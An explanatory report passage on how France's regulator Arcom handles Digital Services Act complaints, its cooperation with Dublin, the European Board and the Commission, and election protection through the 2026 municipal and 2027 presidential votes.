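One complaint filed in Paris can end up with two authorities in Dublin. The Commission can also intervene. It designated Temu as a very large platform two weeks after the complaint and opened its own proceedings that October, partly over addictive design and recommendations.

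In May 2026, two years after UFC-Que Choisir filed the complaint, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still listed it as "Ongoing" in its database of DSA complaints. The database showed no step after the filing, though the authorities may have done work that it does not record.

EDRi listed four later complaints to Arcom, also ongoing:

- In January 2025, the MEP Aurore Lalucq complained about a lack of choice and transparency in recommendations and about the risk of disinformation.
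- In May 2025, an individual, Xavier Brandao, complained about moderation that threatened fundamental rights.
- In July 2025, AI Forensics and eight others complained about advertising targeted with sensitive personal data.
- In October 2025, Amnesty International France complained that a platform was steering young people towards depressive and suicidal content.

Lalucq, Brandao and Amnesty all allege breaches of the systemic-risk rules, which only the Commission can enforce. The advertising complaint concerns X, which is based in Dublin. Arcom therefore cannot decide any of the five complaints alone. The database is skewed towards prominent cases brought by campaigners and public figures, so it provides little evidence about ordinary complaints against French services, where Arcom has more power.

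### X's challenge in Dublin

Many complaints end up in Ireland, so Irish court rulings on how to handle them matter to French users. Coimisiún na Meán has been investigating X's internal complaints procedures, the same kind of channel the photographer would use against Instagram, and X went to the High Court to try to stop the investigation. The investigation could lead to a fine of up to 6% of turnover, according to The Irish Times' *Irish media regulator believes Elon Musk has ‘decisive influence’ over X* (2026).

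X also argued that Coimisiún na Meán had acted unlawfully by referring information it received to its supervisory team, as The Irish Times reported in *X accuses Coimisiún na Meán of ‘kicking the can down the road’* (2026). The objection relates to a weakness in Article 53. A regulator can use complaints as evidence for its general supervision of a company without settling each one, which may be efficient but leaves both the complainant and the company waiting.

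In October 2026, X lost a challenge to how Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles user complaints. X had argued that the regulator was exceeding its powers, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026). A win for X could have made it harder for the regulator to act on complaints from France. The ruling prevents that for now, but it does not make the Irish procedure any faster.

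### How many complaints

Every coordinator must report each year on the complaints it has received and what became of them. Arcom published its first such report, covering both 2024 and 2025, on 18 August 2026, according to Satellifacts' *Arcom : publication de son rapport d'activité 2024-2025* (2026). Ireland's coordinator had published its report on 2024 more than a year earlier.

Germany's coordinator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, according to MLex's *German regulator received 2,000 digital services law complaints in 2025*. Latvia's coordinator, PTAC, received 59. It sent 20 of them abroad: 14 to Ireland, five to the Netherlands and one to Belgium.

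Adjusted for population, the gap between the two countries narrows to roughly 24 complaints per million people in Germany and 32 in Latvia. At those rates, a country of France's size would receive about 1,600 to 2,200 complaints a year. This is an extrapolation, not Arcom's own count, and the number also depends on how well people know the procedure and how easily they can find the form.

Latvia, a small country, also forwarded a third of its complaints to coordinators in other countries, mostly to Ireland. The share could be lower in France, which has more platforms of its own, but French users spend much of their time on the same Irish-based networks.

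### Waves of AI-generated complaints

In *L'Arcom engorgée par des saisines générées à la chaîne par l'IA*, Paquette (2026) reported in November that Arcom had received apparently coordinated "waves of spam" in the preceding months. People were using AI to produce complaints in bulk, hundreds of them about texts or videos on TikTok, Facebook or Instagram. Arcom had seen such campaigns before, but not on this scale.

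A few hundred extra complaints would be a small burden for Arcom's broadcasting work but a larger one for its DSA procedure. If France receives complaints at roughly the German rate, a few hundred would equal several months of normal work. Each may also require Arcom to identify the service, the alleged breach and the competent authority.

Many of these complaints were probably sent to the wrong place, since someone who objects to a particular video should normally send the platform a notice. Chatbots make the mistake harder to spot because they can easily turn an objection to one video into a formal letter alleging breaches of several DSA articles.

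The DSA has few explicit provisions to help coordinators deal with unfounded or excessive complaints. Platforms must, after a warning, stop handling notices and complaints for a time from people who frequently send clearly unfounded ones. Under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, data protection authorities such as the CNIL may refuse manifestly unfounded or excessive requests. Article 53 of the DSA has no similar exception and requires the coordinator to assess the complaints it receives.

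Arcom could group near-identical complaints and assess them together, which would save time without ignoring anyone. Rejecting everything that looks AI-written would be riskier, because a user with poor written French may use a chatbot to describe a real breach, and a coordinated campaign can be right about a platform's failings. If Arcom filters too little, it passes the extra work on to the regulator in Dublin, which also receives complaints from the rest of the EU.

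## How Arcom works with the European Board and the Commission on the largest platforms

Only the Commission can enforce the systemic-risk duties of very large services, but Arcom can influence that work through evidence, expertise and its seat on the European Board for Digital Services.

### Systemic risks and the yearly cycle

Article 34 of the DSA sorts systemic risks into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
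- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security
- harm linked to gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being

Lawful content can contribute to these risks. A video about extreme dieting may be legal, but a recommender system that shows hundreds of them to a 13-year-old could harm her health. The platform could change its recommendations and leave the video online.

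Each service must assess its risks at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The assessment must cover the service's recommender system, moderation, advertising, terms of use and handling of data. Under Article 35, the service must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.

An independent auditor, paid by the company, checks compliance at least once a year. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has one month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't. The company sends the full reports to the Commission and to its own coordinator of establishment, but can remove confidential information from the version it publishes. Arcom is not the coordinator of establishment for any of the 25 services designated by late 2025, so it may have to work from the public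 version.

### Why the Commission enforces these duties

Article 56 gives the Commission exclusive power over these duties. During work on the SREN law, a speaker at the Assemblée nationale compared the arrangement to a building with national regulators on the lower floor.

The argument for central enforcement is based on the platforms' scale. A flaw in TikTok's recommender system can affect users in all 27 member states. Without the Commission, most enforcement would depend on Ireland, and critics had already complained that relying on Ireland slowed enforcement of the GDPR.

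The Commission and the coordinator of establishment can both enforce ordinary duties, such as providing a way to report illegal content. The coordinator loses its power to act on a breach once the Commission opens proceedings over it.

### One vote among 27

The Commission chairs the Board, calls its meetings and prepares the agenda, according to the European Commission's *European Board for Digital Services*. France has one vote, like every other member state, and the Commission has none. Decisions need a simple majority.

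The Board can advise the Commission on cases against very large services, support joint investigations and issue opinions or recommendations to coordinators. These opinions and recommendations are not binding, but a coordinator that does not follow one addressed to it must give reasons. The Board had already held three regular meetings when Arcom officially became France's coordinator in May 2024.

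Much of the detailed work happens in eight working groups, each chaired by the Commission with a national coordinator as vice-chair. The European Board for Digital Services' *Annual Work Plan*, which runs to the end of 2026, lists Arcom as vice-chair of Working Group 3, which covers content moderation, trusted flaggers, dispute settlement and researchers' access to data.

This position is useful to Arcom, which had approved eight of the EU's more than 40 trusted flaggers when the Board adopted the plan. But Ireland holds the vice-chair for the protection of minors, and Slovakia holds the one for elections and disinformation. France has been especially active in both fields.

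The Board and the Commission also publish a yearly overview of systemic risks. The first, published in November 2025, does not assess whether any provider complies with the DSA, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Board for Digital Services and European Commission released first report* (2025). The Board adopted the second on 1 July 2026, according to *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (2026) from AKOS, Slovenia's coordinator.

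### Arcom's routes to a very large service

| Route | When Arcom can use it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the coordinator of establishment (Article 58) | It suspects a breach of ordinary duties that harms users in France | Usually Ireland's coordinator |
| Joint investigation (Article 60) | A suspected breach affects several member states | The coordinator of establishment, which leads |
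| Request to the Commission (Article 65) | It suspects a breach of the extra duties, or a systemic breach of any duty that seriously affects users in France | The Commission |
| Sending evidence (Article 66) | The Commission has opened proceedings and Arcom holds relevant information | The Commission |
| Help with an inspection (Article 69) | The Commission inspects premises in France | The Commission |
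| First check of a researcher's request for data (Article 40) | The researcher belongs to a French research organisation | The coordinator of establishment |

An Article 65 request must name the provisions concerned, describe the facts and explain why Arcom suspects a breach. The Commission has no deadline for answering. If a coordinator of establishment misses its two-month deadline for an Article 58 request, or if the Board disagrees with its answer, the Board can refer the matter to the Commission, which can ask for a review.

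Arcom has worked on data access and has examined a very large service after complaints. It is less clear whether Arcom has sent formal requests under Articles 58 or 65. The European Board for Digital Services describes coordinators as important sources of potential evidence against very large services and wants to make it easier for them to send that evidence. The Board also plans to promote joint investigations and other formal tools, which suggests that coordinators have not yet used them much.

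### Researchers' access to data

Arcom was interested in researchers' access to data before it became coordinator. In *Accès des chercheurs aux données des plateformes* (2023), which followed a public consultation, it argued that the DSA's success would depend partly on researchers' work. Without their findings, regulators have to rely heavily on what companies tell them.

A researcher at a French university who wants internal TikTok data, for example to study how often the platform recommends videos about self-harm to teenagers, can apply directly to Ireland's coordinator or go through Arcom. Arcom would check that she is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed her funding, needs the data she requests and can protect it. She must also promise to publish her results free of charge.

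Arcom then sends its assessment to the Irish coordinator, which makes the final decision. If the Irish coordinator approves the application, it asks TikTok for the data. TikTok has 15 days to seek a change to the request, either because it does not have the data or because sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

Because 27 coordinators make the first checks, similar applications could get different answers. Arcom coordinated work on a common approach, which the Board endorsed in June 2025 (European Board for Digital Services, 2025). This is probably Arcom's clearest contribution to the Board so far. The Commission's detailed rules on access took effect in October 2025.

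Researchers may not get the data even with a common procedure. In July 2026, Arcom was still calling for the DSA's data access tools to be made effective.

### The complaints about X

According to EDRi, Aurore Lalucq complained to Arcom on 8 January 2025 about the lack of choice and transparency in X's recommender system. Under Article 38, very large services must offer a version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations.

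In the foreword to Arcom's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025), Martin Ajdari wrote that Arcom began looking for possible bias in the system after French parliamentarians complained. He did not say what Arcom had found or what it had sent to Dublin or Brussels.

Arcom cannot order X to hand over its code or internal documents, because X has its European base in Dublin. Outside tests might show that new accounts see more posts from one political camp, but it is much harder to tell from them whether X favours those posts or they just attract more replies and shares.

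The Commission can demand internal documents from the platforms it investigates. On 17 January 2025, just over a year after opening its investigation into X, it ordered the company to hand over internal material on its recommender system and recent changes to it. It also ordered X to preserve records of changes made during the rest of the year. The order came nine days after Lalucq's complaint, but this does not show that the complaint caused it. The Commission presented the order as a further step in the existing case, and politicians elsewhere in Europe had raised similar concerns.

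In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros (*Tech Data Insights*, 2025) for misleading blue verification badges, failings in its advertising repository and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. The fine did not settle the complaints about X's recommendations. In January 2026 the Commission widened that part of its investigation to include X's planned move to recommendations based on Grok, the AI model integrated into X.

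French prosecutors investigated X separately, under criminal law. On 12 January 2025, the deputy Éric Bothorel alerted the Paris prosecutor's office to suspected bias in X's algorithms, and a senior official at a French public institution also contacted the office. In July, prosecutors asked the gendarmerie to investigate possible organised tampering with a data-processing system and fraudulent extraction of data. X denied the allegations and called the investigation politically motivated.

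Investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026, and prosecutors summoned Elon Musk and former chief executive Linda Yaccarino for voluntary interviews in April. By then the investigation also covered content produced by Grok, including Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes.

Prosecutors must show that someone committed a crime, but the Commission can act if X failed to assess or reduce a risk, even if nobody meant to manipulate anything. The Commission's case therefore seems better suited to Lalucq's complaint, though it has been slow.

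### Advertising repositories

Article 39 requires very large services to keep a public, searchable record of the advertisements they show. Each entry must include the advertisement, who paid for it, when it ran, how many people it reached and the main targeting criteria. The entry must stay available for a year after the advertisement last appeared.

On 17 July 2026 Arcom published a study of how the advertising repositories required by the DSA work. It covered platforms for user content, marketplaces and search engines, according to Digital Policy Alert's *France* (2026). Arcom concluded that the repositories needed to be more effective, according to Satellifacts' *Arcom : appel à renforcer l’effectivité des registres publicitaires prévus par le DSA* (2026).

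Only the Commission can enforce Article 39, so Arcom's findings are useful mainly as evidence and public pressure. The Commission was already working on the problem. It had fined X and, in December 2025, accepted commitments from TikTok on advertising transparency.

Advertising repositories matter for elections even though Meta and Google stopped accepting political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025. Researchers can use them to look for political advertisements that still get published, or to check whether the same buyer paid for a series of supposedly unrelated campaigns. Both tasks are difficult if the search tool is poor or entries are incomplete.

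### The 2026 municipal elections

Arcom works on elections with VIGINUM, the state service that detects foreign digital interference, and the two signed a cooperation agreement in 2024. VIGINUM investigates suspicious campaigns, while Arcom deals with the platforms. Arcom has no power to flag individual posts to them, so it puts the bodies that flag posts in touch with the right people.

On 7 January, Arcom issued recommendations to platforms for the March 2026 municipal elections. It asked them to set up dedicated teams, promote official voting information, be open about moderation and tell influencers about French election rules. It also asked for contact points and a public summary of each platform's rules on manipulated information. Arcom's *Rapport sur la campagne en vue des élections municipales* (2026) shows that the platforms responded unevenly.

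| Company | French-speaking moderators | Separate meetings with Arcom | Public summary of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | About 550 | Accepted | Published |
| Meta | 606 | Accepted | Sent links first, later published a blog post |
| Google | Disclosed in confidence | Accepted | Published for YouTube; for Search, links to its terms and later a resource page for campaigns |
| Snapchat | About 260 | Accepted | Published |
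| LinkedIn | A few dozen | Accepted | Published |
| Wikimedia | Volunteers | Accepted one, declined a second | Published, but told Arcom only after the vote |
| X | Not disclosed | Declined | Sent to Arcom, not published |

X argued that a joint meeting with all the platforms was sufficient. Arcom disagreed but could not compel X to attend these voluntary meetings. The companies supplied the figures themselves, and none planned to add moderators specifically for the elections. Fact-checkers and researchers told Arcom that their relations with the large platforms had generally worsened.

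A new election protection network, which included Arcom, VIGINUM and the interior ministry, met weekly from January to late March. It reported four foreign operations aimed at the elections. Some sought to disrupt the vote, while others appeared to be purely commercial. VIGINUM's discoveries included fake local news sites and a fake campaign site designed to discredit a candidate for mayor of Paris. The network considered the threat moderate because few people saw the content. The campaigns may simply have been weak, so their small audience doesn't prove that the platforms' precautions worked.

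### Preparing for the 2027 presidential vote

EU tools should play a larger part in the spring 2027 presidential election than in the municipal vote. The Commission's election guidelines apply to local votes only if risk assessments identify likely harm. The rapid response system, which lets participating organisations alert platforms to urgent problems, starts automatically for general elections but was available for the municipal vote only in exceptional circumstances.

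French law also offers a faster remedy, in which a judge must rule within 48 hours. Candidates, parties and prosecutors can ask the judge to stop the deliberate, large-scale spread of false claims by artificial or automated means if those claims could distort the vote. The procedure covers presidential elections but did not cover the municipal ones.

Arcom wants closer coordination between French authorities, more dialogue with platforms and more media education before the vote. In July 2026, parliament was considering a bill that would also make Arcom responsible for most of the EU's new rules on political advertising and parts of its AI Act.

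On 19 November 2026, Arcom announced rules that would include content creators in its arrangements for protecting the election. Creators questioned the plan. Ajdari responded to concerns about censorship in a post on 2 December, saying that including creators was the opposite of censorship, according to Svoboda (2026).

The DSA is an unlikely legal basis for requiring creators to balance political views, because its duties fall on the services that carry their posts. Arcom's power to regulate political balance on radio and television comes from France's 1986 broadcasting law. Under EU law, some video channels can count as audiovisual media services in their own right, which could bring a professional YouTube channel within that framework. Applying the same rules to someone who occasionally posts about politics would be harder to justify.

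The distinction also affects the censorship objection, because asking a large channel to give candidates fair access would be different from asking a platform to remove opinions. But creators could still avoid politics altogether if the rules are vague or hard to follow.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

In 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA. OpenAI, which runs it, must therefore assess and reduce the service's systemic risks, pay for yearly audits and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can investigate and fine the company for breaching these duties.

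Arcom worries that chatbots may invent facts about election candidates or their programmes. It cites a January 2026 survey by Ipsos BVA and the Fondation Jean-Jaurès, which found that nearly half of French people were prepared to use generative AI for political information and that a quarter had already asked a model about a politician or party.

Arcom has no direct control over ChatGPT because OpenAI's European base is in Dublin, but it can send the Commission evidence that ChatGPT repeatedly makes errors about French candidates and ask it to assess a suspected breach. Arcom can also do the first check of French researchers' applications for ChatGPT data.

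The designation does not make ChatGPT an online platform, so it does not entitle French trusted flaggers to priority when they report an illegal answer.

The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. For ChatGPT, they will begin by early April 2027, shortly before the presidential vote.
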